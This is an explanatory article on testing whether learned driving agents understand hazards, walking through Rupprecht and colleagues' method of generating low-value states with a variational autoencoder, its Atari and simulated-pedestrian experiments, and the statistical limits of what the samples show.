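# Testing whether a learned driving agent understands hazards, using sampled simulator scenes

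## What does it mean for a driving agent to understand a hazard?

A driving agent is a program that turns a car's sensor input into steering, braking or a short planned path. Engineers long built such programs as a chain of separate parts for perception, prediction, planning and control. Much current research replaces the chain with one neural network that learns to turn camera images directly into driving actions. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui et al., 2026) traces this "end-to-end" approach back to ALVINN and NVIDIA's DAVE-2, two early networks that produced control commands directly.

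Programmers don't write rules about people, red lights or other cars into a learned driving network. It learns how to respond to them in training, and a high average score doesn't show whether it learned the right thing or something that merely worked on the roads in its training data. Testers therefore build scenes in a simulator or alter recorded images, and observe how the agent's driving changes.

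### How a driving agent learns

A car is travelling at 8 metres per second (about 29 km/h), and a pedestrian is standing at the kerb 12 metres ahead. That moment is a *scene*, and it becomes a *scenario* when played forward in time.

The *state* is everything the agent receives at one moment. *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal, 2019) gives one of its driving agents a state of four consecutive segmentation frames, images in which every pixel has a label such as road, car or person. A single frame would show where the pedestrian is standing, and four in a row also show whether she has started to walk. The *policy* is the learned program, viewed as a rule that assigns an action to each state. At the crossing, it chooses between holding speed and braking. A *simulator* is software that computes the next state from the current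 state and the chosen action. It also moves the pedestrian, according to rules its builders wrote.

One way to obtain a policy is imitation. Engineers record a human driver and fit the network to the recording. In the notation of Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, training looks for the network settings $\theta$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(y_i, \pi_\theta(o_i)\big),$$

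where $o_i$ is a recorded observation, $y_i$ is what the human did next, $\pi_\theta(o_i)$ is what the network would do, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the mismatch. If the human slowed down at the crossing, the network learns to output a slowing path. Nothing in the formula marks the pedestrian as the reason for it. The formula is also indifferent to which side an error falls on. A plan that stops half a metre short of where the human stopped and a plan that stops half a metre beyond it can carry the same penalty, though only the longer one may touch the pedestrian.

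The other way is reinforcement learning, in which the agent acts, usually in a simulator, and receives a *reward*, a numerical score for each step. Rupprecht and colleagues rewarded their agent for speed and for avoiding pedestrians. Training pushes the agent towards actions with a high *return*, the discounted sum of future rewards, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less (at $\gamma = 0.95$, a reward ten steps away is multiplied by about 0.6). Because the future is uncertain, the agent estimates the *expected return* from a state, also called the state's value. The expected return from taking a particular action in that state is the action's *Q-value*.

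Suppose that at the crossing, each second of normal driving earns 1 point, a collision with the pedestrian loses 100 points and ends the drive at once, and ten seconds remain. Without discounting, braking has a Q-value of 7 because it loses three seconds of progress. If $p$ is the chance that the pedestrian steps out, holding speed has a Q-value of $10(1-p) - 100p$, or $10 - 110p$. This is higher than the Q-value of braking whenever $p$ is below 3/110, about 2.7%.

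The agent can only learn $p$ from the pedestrians it met in training. If none of them stepped in front of a car, $p$ is zero in the training data. The 100-point penalty then adds nothing to the sum, and a larger one wouldn't either, so the agent holds its speed. Rupprecht and colleagues trained an agent among careful pedestrians like these, and it later hit distracted ones.

Current systems often combine both methods. Yang, Wang and colleagues describe training an agent by imitation first, then correcting its remaining errors in a post-training stage that uses a teacher program, comparisons between pairs of plans, or a reward.

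### Recognition, response and severity

Rupprecht and colleagues concluded that their agent "has very likely not understood the severity of hitting pedestrians". "Not understood" could describe several faults with different remedies. The network might be insensitive to people, it might be sensitive to them but steer the wrong way, or it might treat a person like a traffic cone. Instead of asking whether an agent understands a hazard, a tester can check three properties of its behavior without any theory of what goes on inside the network.

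Recognition means that the agent's behaviour depends on the hazard. The direct check uses a *counterfactual pair*, two copies of one scene that differ in a single element. For example, one copy includes a pedestrian and the other does not, and the test is whether the agent's plan changes. Sometimes recognition is impossible. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent trained in a simulator without emergency vehicles. If the agent's state has no feature for an ambulance, roads with and without one are the same state to it, and it drives on confidently in both. More training in that simulator cannot help, because the two situations call for different actions and the policy can assign only one.

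Response means that the agent's behaviour changes in the right direction and in time. To stop 2 metres short of a pedestrian at distance $d$, a car at speed $v$ must brake at $v^2 / 2(d-2)$. At the crossing, this is 3.2 m/s², a firm but ordinary stop. If the car waits half a second before braking, it is 8 metres away and needs 5.3 m/s². If it waits a full second, it needs 16 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can deliver on a dry road.

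An agent can recognise a hazard without responding to it appropriately. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) erased the pedestrian from recorded street images and compared the plans that six publicly released driving models made with and without her, but did not carry the plans out. SimLingo changed its plan in more scenes than the other five combined, even when the team counted only changes of at least half a metre that also exceeded the effect of darkening the image. Its plans therefore depended on the pedestrian, but including her moved the planned path closer to her in 32 scenes and further away in 13. SimLingo's developers had trained it in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and its trouble with real photographs probably explains part of this. A test that rewarded sensitivity to pedestrians, whether the plan moved towards or away from them, would still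 have ranked SimLingo first.

Severity, which is separate from the likelihood of a collision, means the agent's behaviour changes more when the harm would be greater. In the invented example, raising the penalty from 100 to 1,000 points lowers the collision risk at which braking is worthwhile from 2.7% to 0.3%, so an agent that had learned the difference would brake on much weaker evidence. An agent cannot learn that difference from a reward that subtracts the same 100 points for hitting a person as for hitting a traffic cone.

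DiffusionDrive, another of the six models, comes close to responding to a hazard without regard to its severity. It reacted to the pedestrian in few scenes, but when it did, its plan typically kept about 2 metres more clearance. On a different set of images, Yang, Huang and colleagues ranked scenes by required braking, using the formula above. They found that the safety DiffusionDrive gained from having the pedestrian in view did not rise with required braking and, if anything, fell (a rank correlation of −0.28, on a scale from −1 to 1). This is imperfect evidence about severity, because required braking grows not only with speed, which makes a collision worse, but also with closeness, which only makes it more likely. The recorded human drivers reached just 0.13 on the same measure, since a driver who already yields every time has little room to yield more.

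### Why an ordinary test score can miss a failure

Machine-learning researchers usually test an agent on data they set aside from training. The test scenes are new to the agent, but they come from the same distribution as the training scenes, so whatever is rare in one is rare in the other. Dangerous moments are very rare. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6,391,012 miles of recent driving logs from Waymo, the robotaxi company. Automatic filters for unusual situations kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1%, and human reviewers discarded some 70% of those, leaving 0.03% of the original miles. Collecting more data helps only slowly because, as *Dash2Sim* (2026) points out, each additional hour of fleet driving consists mostly of common situations.

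Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) note in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that random testing needs at least $1/\epsilon$ trials to establish with confidence that an agent's failure rate is below $\epsilon$. An agent that fails at exactly the rate $\epsilon$ still has about a 37% chance of getting through $1/\epsilon$ trials without a failure, and reducing that chance to 5% takes roughly three times as many trials. If the tolerable rate is one at-fault crash per 100 million miles, the test drive must be at least 100 million miles long. In the paper's experiments with a simulated car, random testing took a median of 1,000 episodes to find one crash.

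Averaging then hides the few hazards the test set contains. A common score on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, is the distance between the agent's planned path and the path the human took. When Yang, Huang and colleagues erased the pedestrian from the images, this distance barely changed, moving by at most 0.07 metres for any of the six models.

Developers can also train a model to maximize its benchmark score. NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark, combines collision avoidance, staying on the road, progress and comfort into one number, and according to the post-training survey, some teams use that number directly as the reward. A high score then partly reflects training on the metric. The leading models' NAVSIM scores are now so close that the differences between them are hard to interpret.

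### Where telling scenes come from

Since waiting for dangerous scenes is slow, testers make them or go looking for them. There are five main ways.

- Replaying logs puts the agent into recorded traffic, as in *DriveE2E* (2025), which rebuilds real intersections and the traffic on them inside CARLA.
- Writing scenarios by hand means scripting a known danger, such as the stopped, oncoming or crossing vehicle in tests modelled on Euro NCAP, the European car-safety programme.
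- Generating states relies on a generative model, a network that produces new states resembling the ones in its training set, or on related software such as the system in *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026), which turns ordinary nuScenes drives into crashes and near-crashes.
- Searching for failures leaves the choice of starting conditions to an algorithm that looks for the ones in which this particular agent is most likely to fail.
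- Editing real frames changes one thing in a recorded camera image and runs the agent again with, in the protocol of *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026), all its other inputs fixed.

It is hard to get test scenes that are both realistic and dangerous. Driving logs record real traffic but seldom contain an emergency. A tester can generate any number of emergencies, but *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) warns that a generator steered towards danger may optimize a crude proxy for it and produce impossible scenes, or keep producing a narrow set of cases.

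### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

A tester can use a scene from any source in two ways. In an *open-loop* test, the agent receives the state and produces a plan, which the tester reads but does not carry out. In a *closed-loop* test, the car follows the plan, and the next state shows the world from the car's new position.

Suppose the agent brakes slightly too gently at the crossing. In an open-loop test, it incurs a small error on that frame, and the next frame still shows the view from the human driver's position. In a closed-loop test, it arrives half a metre further on and slightly too fast, and has to plan from there. If it learned by imitation, it may never have seen such a state, because the human driver never got into it, so its next error may be larger. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) therefore treats a low error on recorded data as necessary but insufficient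 evidence that an agent can drive.

A model that plans well from recorded scenes can still fail often when its plans control the car. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested released driving models on ordinary turns at junctions. NAVSIM scores a four-second plan made from one recorded moment, and on its turns the plans of four models succeeded in 86 to 95% of cases. In three photorealistic closed-loop simulators, the same models passed between 9 and 68% of the turns, under a more lenient rule. Most of the failures did not involve traffic; the car typically left the road or hit something beside it. When the car was rotated by just 4 degrees towards each model's weak side at the entry to the junction, three models failed between a fifth and a third of the turns they otherwise passed. NAVSIM's second version comes closer to a closed loop by adding views rendered in advance near the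 human driver's later position, but the agent still never faces a view that its own plan produced.

Open-loop tests have other weaknesses. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that they often penalise a valid alternative, such as passing behind the pedestrian where the human driver chose to wait, and that the other road users typically do not react to the agent. Closed-loop results depend on the simulator's physics, the software that converts a plan into steering, and chance. The source material can also limit the choice of test. An edited photograph normally permits only an open-loop test, because no camera recorded what the car would have encountered after leaving the human's path. A closed-loop test requires a simulator, where the pedestrian again follows either scripted rules or a recorded track.

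## How can a scene be generated that shows what the agent fears?

An agent "fears" a state only in the sense that its expected return from that state is low. A tester normally presents a scene and reads off the expected return. To generate a feared scene, the tester instead chooses a very low return and has a computer search for scenes that produce it. If those scenes are full of imminent crashes with other cars but never include a person in front of the car, the agent may not have learned that people matter. Rupprecht and colleagues built a method on this idea and tried it on Atari video games as well as on their simulated car. The figures that follow come from their 2019 preprint, which has the same abstract as the version published in 2020 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

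### Why the search does not work on pixels

The obvious approach is to start from a random image and adjust its pixels. Because the agent is a neural network, a computer can calculate whether brightening each pixel would raise or lower the expected return. It changes every pixel slightly to move the return in the desired direction, and repeats this many times until the agent assigns the image an extreme value. This technique, called activation maximisation, works well on networks that classify photographs.

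Rupprecht and colleagues searched for images that scored well on a target for a game-playing agent, a deep Q-network (DQN), which outputs a Q-value for each action. The search failed because the images it produced scored very well but looked nothing like the game. Blurring the image between steps didn't help, and neither did penalising abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels or randomly shifting, rotating and cropping the image.

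Their explanation is that the agent's visual features are too simple. A Pong agent needs only the positions of the ball and two paddles, so its network does not guide the search towards a realistic image of the rest of the screen. The search space is also enormous. A 128 by 128 pixel segmentation image with ten possible labels per pixel has $10^{16384}$ versions, nearly all of them noise.

*Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) reports similar trouble with an existing method that looks for features that would alter a network's decision if changed. The method filled the Atari frames with "snow".

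### Training a network to draw plausible states

Rupprecht and colleagues therefore restricted the search to images that resemble the game. They let the trained agent play, recorded 10,000 frames, and used them to train a *variational autoencoder*, a pair of networks called the encoder and the decoder. The encoder compresses a frame into 100 numbers, and the decoder reconstructs the frame from them. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a *latent space*, where nearby points should decode to similar frames. (Strictly, the encoder outputs a mean and a spread for each number, and the decoder uses values drawn at random from those distributions.) The agent does not change during this process.

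Training minimises a sum of three terms,

$$L = L_{\text{image}} + \eta\, L_{\text{agent}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{Gauss}},$$

where $\eta$ and $\lambda$ set how much the second and third terms count.

The image term compares the original frame $s$ with the redrawn frame $\hat{s}$, pixel by pixel:

$$L_{\text{image}} = \sum_i w_i\,(s_i - \hat{s}_i)^2.$$

In a plain autoencoder, all the weights $w_i$ are equal, so small objects disappear from the reconstruction. Suppose a Pong frame has 84 by 84 pixels and the ball, which the agent must see to play, covers four of them. Leaving out the ball adds no more to the loss than getting every pixel wrong by 2.4% of the brightness range, so the network mainly learns to reconstruct the background.

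The weights in the new method come from the agent's *saliency map*, an estimate of how strongly each pixel influences the agent's output. Rupprecht and colleagues computed it with guided backpropagation, which traces the output back through the network to the pixels, and then smoothed the result. In their Atari games, the maps highlighted the player and the enemies. If half of the total weight falls on the ball's four pixels, a reconstruction without the ball has a very large weighted error.

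Olson and colleagues cite two criticisms of saliency maps. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) found that some mapping techniques produced the same map even after the network's parameters were randomized, and Atrey and colleagues (2020) concluded that saliency maps alone can lead people to wrong conclusions about an agent. These problems matter less here because the map is used only to guide the decoder's training, not to explain the agent's behavior. A bad map would be noticeable because the decoder would leave out things the agent needs.

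A redrawn frame can look right to a person but still have the ball one pixel too high, which may be enough to change the agent's move. To discourage such errors during training, the agent term $L_{\text{agent}}$ penalises any difference between the agent's outputs for the original and redrawn frames.

The third term keeps the latent space usable. An ordinary autoencoder only has to redraw the frames it receives, so it may scatter them across the latent space with gaps in between. Olson and colleagues describe these gaps as "holes", and a point inside one decodes to an unrealistic image. The Gaussian term pulls the encoder's output for every frame towards a standard bell curve centred on zero, which packs the frames together. For one coordinate with mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$, the usual form of this penalty is

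$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\big).$$

It is zero only when $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$. When $\sigma = 1$, it is 0.5 for $\mu = 1$ and 4.5 for $\mu = 3$.

### Searching the latent space

Once the decoder works, the search has 100 numbers to adjust instead of many thousands of pixels. It looks for the latent point $x$ that minimises

$$E(x) = T\big(A(g(x))\big) + \alpha R(x).$$

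The decoder $g$ turns $x$ into a state, and the agent $A$ turns that state into Q-values. The *target function* $T$ turns the Q-values into a single number that is low when the state is the kind the tester wants. The regulariser $R$ again penalises straying from the bell curve.

The search starts at a random point. At each step, the computer calculates how $E$ would change if each of the 100 numbers moved slightly, then moves them all in the direction that lowers $E$. Both networks stay fixed. A new random start usually leads to a different state, so repeating the search gives the tester a set of samples to examine.

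If the weight $\alpha$ is too small, the search can reach points where the decoder had no training and produce meaningless images again, while too large a weight makes every sample an ordinary moment of play. People who test image classifiers face a related choice. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) examines truncation, which keeps latent points close to the average, and how it changes the space in which a tester looks for inputs near a classifier's decision boundary.

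### What the search can look for

The tester chooses the target function, and Rupprecht and colleagues propose several. These can be used to search for states in which even the best action has a low Q-value, or states in which even the worst action has a high one. Others are for finding the largest gap in Q-value between the best and worst actions, or states in which one chosen action, such as braking, has a high value. The supplement adds searches for high and low values under a randomly chosen action. The signs in the printed formulas don't all fit a single minimisation, so it is safer to go by the stated purpose of each search.

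To find the best action's value, the method uses a soft maximum, a weighted average in which higher Q-values get much more weight:

$$M_\beta(q) = \frac{\sum_i q_i\, e^{\beta q_i}}{\sum_k e^{\beta q_k}}.$$

An ordinary maximum depends only on the best action, so the search direction would jump whenever a different action became the best. The soft maximum changes smoothly, and its sharpness $\beta$ controls how closely it approximates the ordinary maximum.

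For a state with three actions worth −2, −5 and −1, setting $\beta = 1$ gives weights of $e^{-2}$, $e^{-5}$ and $e^{-1}$, or about 0.135, 0.007 and 0.368. The weighted sum is −0.672 and the weights add up to 0.510, so the soft maximum is −1.32, compared with a true maximum of −1. For a second state with values 4, 1 and 3, the soft maximum is 3.64 and the true maximum is 4. A search for bad prospects would therefore select the first state. Raising $\beta$ to 5 changes the soft maxima to −1.01 and 3.99.

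The soft minimum works the same way with the signs reversed, and the gap is the difference between the two.

| Search | Quantity | State with (−2, −5, −1) | State with (4, 1, 3) | Preferred state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad prospects | soft maximum, pushed down | −1.32 | 3.64 | first |
| Good prospects | soft minimum, pushed up | −4.79 | 1.35 | second |
| Critical choice | gap, pushed up | 3.47 | 2.28 | first |
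| One action (here the third) | its Q-value, pushed up | −1 | 3 | second |

The search for bad prospects can miss a hazard that the agent knows how to avoid. In the invented crossing from the previous section, braking was worth 7 points, while holding speed was worth 10 on an empty road and −100 if the pedestrian was certain to step out. The hazard therefore lowers the best value only from 10 to 7, but it widens the gap between the two actions from 3 to 107. A search for bad prospects would more likely settle on a pedestrian so close that braking no longer helps, because both actions are then worth about −100. A tester who wants to know whether the agent understands avoidable danger should also run the gap search.

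An older method finds such moments without generating anything. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (2022), Huang and colleagues (2018) call a state critical if its actions differ greatly in Q-value, and show people examples of the agent in such states. Recorded states are real, but they can't include a hazard the agent never met, such as a distracted pedestrian.

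### How faithful and how new the generated frames were

Rupprecht and colleagues checked the decoder by running the game as usual but showing the agent only frames redrawn by the decoder. If the decoder keeps everything the agent needs, the score should not fall. The table gives average scores over 20 runs.

| Frames the agent received | Pong | Atlantis | Q*bert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real frames | 14 | 108 | 64 |
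| Redrawn by a plain variational autoencoder | −8 | 95 | 26 |
| Redrawn, with saliency weighting only | 4 | 98 | 28 |
| Redrawn, full method | 14 | 109 | 31 |

In Pong, a negative score means the agent lost. The plain autoencoder turned a winning agent into a losing one, as one would expect if the ball had vanished. Saliency weighting recovered 12 of the 22 lost points, and the agent term recovered the other 10. In Atlantis, the extra terms were hardly needed because the plain autoencoder already kept 88% of the score.

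On Q*bert, the full method recovered only 5 of the 38 points that the plain autoencoder lost, and the agent still scored less than half of what it scored on real frames. The decoder evidently drops or distorts something this agent relies on, so a tester should be wary of drawing strong conclusions from generated Q*bert states. All three games are Atari games, so the scores don't establish how much of a street scene the decoder preserved.

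In a second check, the team tested whether the method produces new states or just copies its training frames. For each generated road scene, they found the closest training frame and counted the pixels that differed by at least 25% in at least one channel. In 73% of the samples, more than 20% of the pixels differed. In 16% of the samples, more than 30% did, and in 1%, more than 50% did. On average, about a quarter of the pixels differed, which is high for scenes that share the same layout of road, buildings and sky.

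This rules out plain copying, but counting pixels is a crude way to measure novelty in traffic. In a frame of 128 by 128 pixels, a pedestrian 10 pixels wide and 25 high covers only 1.5% of the image. A sample that placed her in the car's path on an otherwise familiar street would therefore count as a near copy, while one with a slightly different skyline could count as new.

More tellingly, the team compared one generated frame from Seaquest, an Atari submarine game, with the training frame whose target value was most similar. The training frame showed the submarine in a similar situation but with the enemies in different places. The decoder had apparently recombined familiar objects into an arrangement it had not been shown.

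### The submarine that ran out of air

The first flaw the method exposed was in an agent playing the same game, Seaquest. The player shoots enemies and rescues divers, and has to surface regularly because the submarine's oxygen runs out. Rupprecht and colleagues searched for states in which the agent gave a high Q-value to one action, then repeated the search for the other actions.

Many of the samples showed a nearly empty oxygen meter. The meter was low in samples for the action "up", the only reasonable move when air is short, but also in samples for the other actions. The agent was assigning high values to carrying on as before while it was about to suffocate, which suggested that it had not learned why surfacing matters. The team then watched the agent play several games and found that suffocation was its main cause of death, ahead of collisions with enemies.

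The samples alone were not enough evidence, because the decoder might have drawn low oxygen meters regardless of the target function. It learned from frames that the agent had gathered itself, and an agent that seldom surfaces spends much of its time short of air. The samples gave the team a reason to look at oxygen, and the games confirmed the suspicion. The team acknowledges that someone could have found the same flaw by going through the 10,000 recorded frames, but looking at a handful of samples is much quicker.

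### What a sample leaves open

It is harder to interpret the absence of a scene. Suppose a tester searches for states to which the agent assigns a low value, and no sample shows a person close to the front of the car. The agent may not assign a low value to such states, which is the flaw the tester is looking for. Or the training frames may have contained no such scene, so the decoder can't draw one. Or the agent may assign a low value to the scene but an even lower one to a crash with a truck, so the search keeps returning truck crashes.

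The saliency weighting complicates this further, because if people in the frame barely influence the agent's output, their pixels get little weight and the decoder may leave them out. Their absence would still be a symptom of the agent's insensitivity, but it would not show what value the agent assigns to a collision. The tester can easily separate some of these cases by encoding a real frame with a pedestrian in it and checking whether the pedestrian is still there after decoding.

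A low expected return doesn't necessarily mean that the agent has recognized a hazard. An agent rewarded for speed may have a low expected return in a traffic jam, where nothing is dangerous. *SPHINX* (2026) notes that when methods search for high-loss scenarios, quite different scenarios can produce the same loss while exposing different weaknesses, so a high loss alone doesn't reveal why the policy fails or what visual evidence it uses. Similarly, even when a sample does show a hazard, a low expected return doesn't identify its cause. If the frame contains a red light, two cars and a cyclist, any of them could have lowered the return.

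Some generated states may also be impossible. *Consciousness-Inspired Spatio-Temporal Abstractions for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) discusses this problem for Skipper, an agent that plans by generating intermediate goals. Its generator can place the agent in a cell that it could never reach from the start. The value estimator was not trained on such states, so its estimates for them are unreliable. A car half inside a building may get a very low expected return, but that would reveal nothing about how the agent drives. The Gaussian penalty makes such frames less likely but does not exclude them.

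### Later methods

Some later methods look for the smallest change to a state that would make the agent act differently. This produces a counterfactual pair, but the network determines what to change, whereas the tester did so in the pedestrian-removal test. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found only five methods that explain an agent with such counterfactual states. Three of them use generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and a second learns to tell them from real ones.

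Olson and colleagues' method, one of the three, uses an encoder to compress a game frame. A second network, the discriminator, predicts the agent's action from the compressed scene. The encoder learns to make that prediction fail, so it keeps the scene but removes information that would reveal the action. A generator then redraws the frame from the compressed scene and the agent's action probabilities. Without the discriminator, the generator did not use the probabilities, because the compressed scene already contained enough information to redraw the frame. To make a counterfactual, the method keeps the compressed scene fixed, shifts the agent's internal representation until the desired action becomes more likely, and redraws the frame. In one Space Invaders example, an enemy disappears and the agent's move changes from "move left and shoot" to "move right".

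The method is intended for acceptance testing, in which the future user of an agent decides whether it is fit for the job. In a user study, people without machine-learning expertise were better at identifying a flawed agent when they saw these counterfactuals than when they saw similar frames from the real game or no explanation. As a test of hazards, the method is limited because it works with the agent's choice of action rather than its expected return, and it does not cover the long-term effects of following a policy. The changes can also go wrong. The survey shows a Ms. Pac-Man state made with this method in which Ms. Pac-Man is missing. From the same starting frame, a later method by Huber and colleagues (2023) moved her to a safe part of the maze.

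*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) adds a reverse model to a world model, which is a network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The user names the action that the agent should have taken, and the reverse model generates the state in which the agent would have taken it. Suppose a pedestrian was waiting at the kerb and the car held its speed when the user expected it to brake. The generated state might show the pedestrian already on the road. The user would learn that a pedestrian waiting at the kerb was not enough to make the car brake.

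Other researchers generate the setting of a drive and have a simulator render it. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) does this for planners that work from camera images. It first trains a simplified copy of the planner that works from a map-like view of the traffic. A computer can trace the effect of small changes through this copy, much as Rupprecht and colleagues traced them through agent and decoder. The method then adjusts the path of another vehicle until it endangers the copy. It computes a safe way out of each attack and discards scenes that have none, which removes the unavoidable crashes that a search for bad prospects tends to find. Finally, it renders the remaining scenes as photorealistic video and uses them to retrain the original planner.

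Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, generate the starting conditions of a whole episode. In their parking task, these conditions are the car's position and heading, the target space, and which other spaces are occupied. Fixed rules exclude occupied targets and starting positions too close to parked cars, so every task is solvable. Their tool, Indago, trains a classifier on the starting conditions from the agent's training, labelled by whether the agent failed. It then searches for new conditions with a high predicted chance of failure and runs the agent only in those with the highest. It does not use the agent's own value estimates. Across three tasks (parking, a walking humanoid and a self-driving car), Indago found 50% more failures than the sampling method of Uesato and colleagues, and the failures were on average 78% more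 varied.

A method that learns from recorded failures can find dangerous situations to which the agent assigns a high value, but only if they occurred in training. Indago would not have generated distracted pedestrians, because it keeps its new conditions within the rules that applied during training. *DreamTest* (2026) points out that a failure label from early in training may no longer be true of the finished agent, and that a search starting from known failures may find the same ones again. It therefore reruns the recorded conditions with the final agent and counts only new failures. By this stricter count, its best combinations of world model and search algorithm found more failures on average than the alternatives on all three benchmarks.

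## What did the test with careful and distracted pedestrians find?

Rupprecht and colleagues built a 3D driving simulator to try their search on something closer to a real task than an Atari game. They trained agents in it with A2C (advantage actor-critic), a form of reinforcement learning in which one network output, the *actor*, chooses the action and another, the *critic*, estimates the expected return. In the first experiment, the search found an agent that seemed to brake for no reason. In the second, the search led the team to suspect, correctly, that an agent would hit pedestrians.

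### Needless braking on an empty road

The first agent had to drive as fast as possible without swerving or hitting people crossing the road. Its state consisted of eight consecutive frames, each with a depth image, a segmentation image and a greyscale image. Rupprecht and colleagues searched for states using two target functions, one of them the brake action, and published three random samples for each.

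Moving cars and people were the most prominent objects in the braking samples, as one would hope. But one sample showed an empty road. The team counted this as a flaw and noted that inappropriate braking is a well-known problem in automated driving.

This evidence is weak because with one of three samples, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 1% to 91%. The published image also shows only the segmentation part of the first of the eight frames, so a car or a person might appear in a later one. With Seaquest, the team later watched the agent play and confirmed that it kept running out of air, but they don't report a similar check of how often the driving agent braked on empty roads.

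### An agent trained among careful pedestrians

For the second experiment, Rupprecht and colleagues built two versions of the simulated town. In one, "reasonable pedestrians" crossed only at traffic lights or when no car was coming. The team chose this behaviour to imitate data collected on real roads, where people seldom run in front of a car. In the other, "distracted pedestrians" looked at their phones while crossing and ignored approaching cars.

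The agent trained only among the reasonable pedestrians. Its state was simpler than in the first experiment, with four segmentation frames and no depth or greyscale images. The team then searched for states with a low expected return and published 16 samples. They concluded that the agent was aware of traffic lights, other cars and intersections because these appeared in the samples. None of the samples showed the car about to hit a person.

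The team inferred that the agent did not recognise how critical pedestrians are. They state this without qualification in the main text, but write "very likely" in the caption under the samples. To check, they put the agent among the distracted pedestrians, and it ran people over.

Neither the preprint nor the abstract of the ICLR version gives a collision rate. The preprint also doesn't report how many drives the team ran or how often the same agent hit someone among the reasonable pedestrians. It establishes that collisions happened, but the agent could have hit half of the people who stepped out or one in two hundred.

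Some of the collisions may have been unavoidable. If a car is travelling at 8 metres per second and someone steps out 4 metres ahead, the car has to brake immediately at 8 m/s² to stop in time. This is close to the limit of ordinary tyres on a dry road, and any delay makes it impossible. Even an agent that understood pedestrians perfectly would hit some people who behaved like this. To find out how many of the collisions the agent could have avoided, the team would have needed to compare it with a second agent trained among distracted pedestrians.

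### How much 16 samples can rule out

Suppose that a share $p$ of all the states this search returns would show an imminent collision with a person. The chance that 16 independent samples include no such state is $(1-p)^{16}$. To find the largest share that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5% and solve for $p$:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/16} \approx 0.17.$$

Even if about one state in six showed the car driving straight at a pedestrian, 16 samples could include none of them. Lowering this upper bound to 5% takes 59 samples without such a state, and lowering it to 1% takes 299. A tester can collect that many with some more computing and more time checking the images.

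The calculation assumes that the 16 samples are independent. Rupprecht and colleagues describe the samples in their first driving experiment as random, but not these 16. If they picked the clearest images, or if several searches ended in nearly the same scene, the true bound is higher than 17%. The bound also applies only to the scenes the search returns, not to how often people step out in front of cars.

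How strongly the missing pedestrians suggest a flaw depends on how often the search would produce pedestrians for an agent that had learned to avoid hitting them. If they appeared in 30% of such an agent's samples, the chance of seeing none in 16 samples would be about 0.3%. If they appeared in 5%, the chance would be 44%, and their absence would be weak evidence of a flaw. The true rate is unknown because the team did not run the search on such an agent. A rate near 5% is quite possible, because a search for situations likely to end badly tends to miss hazards that the agent knows how to avoid.

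Sixteen samples from a search are still more useful than 16 ordinary test drives if the search can reach the bad states, because it targets them directly. In experiments by Uesato and colleagues, a simulated car failed if it hit a wall, and the expected number of random episodes needed to find a failure ranged from 200 to 2,700 across five agents. Even the worst of these agents would have had about a 92% chance of completing 16 random episodes without a crash.

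### Whether the generator could draw a near-collision

The decoder learned to draw scenes from frames that the trained agent had collected on its own drives. With reasonable pedestrians, those frames probably showed people on the pavement and people crossing in front of a stopped car, but they may not have shown anyone in the path of a moving car. To depict a near-collision, the four frames of a state must also show the person getting larger from one frame to the next. The decoder may never have seen such a sequence. If so, the search could not have returned one, whatever value the agent assigned to it.

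A very good agent would also produce samples without endangered pedestrians, because it keeps its distance from people and the recording of its drives contains no near-collisions. Such samples could therefore come from an agent that ignores people or from one that takes great care around them.

Some evidence suggests that the decoder could have drawn such a scene. In the first experiment, pedestrians appeared in the samples for braking, so the method can draw them in at least one setting. However, that agent was different and had a richer state, and a state that calls for braking can show a person who is still well ahead of the car. The generated Seaquest frame suggests that a decoder can also rearrange familiar objects, but moving a few enemies around a screen is easier than generating an approach absent from its training data.

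The objection is weaker against Rupprecht and colleagues' claim that the experiment shows how a tester can find biases in the training data by looking critically at the samples. If the decoder couldn't draw a near-collision because the recording contained none, the missing pedestrians do point to a bias in the data. But in a simulator, a tester can find that bias more simply by counting the recorded frames in which a person is in the car's path, without training a generator. The generator is worth training only if the samples also reveal how the agent values what it sees, and the objection still applies to that claim.

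### What the second environment confirmed

After looking at the samples, Rupprecht and colleagues suspected that the agent would endanger pedestrians, and in the test it did run them over. The drives among distracted pedestrians did not involve the decoder, so neither the decoder's limits nor the small number of samples can have affected the results.

This confirms that an agent trained only among people who stay out of its way will hit at least some people who don't. It also makes one innocent explanation for the missing pedestrians in the samples much less likely, namely that the agent braked for them so well that they never worsened its prospects. An agent that good would hit people only when the collision was unavoidable.

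The team found the flaw, but they had planted it and knew where to look, because they built the two environments to validate that the method could identify problematic behaviour. This one success does not confirm that missing pedestrians are a reliable warning sign, because it doesn't give a rate of false alarms. To measure that rate, the team would have had to run the search on agents without the flaw and count how often it wrongly suggested one. They acknowledge in the paper's conclusion that the driving experiments focused on weaknesses in constructed scenarios.

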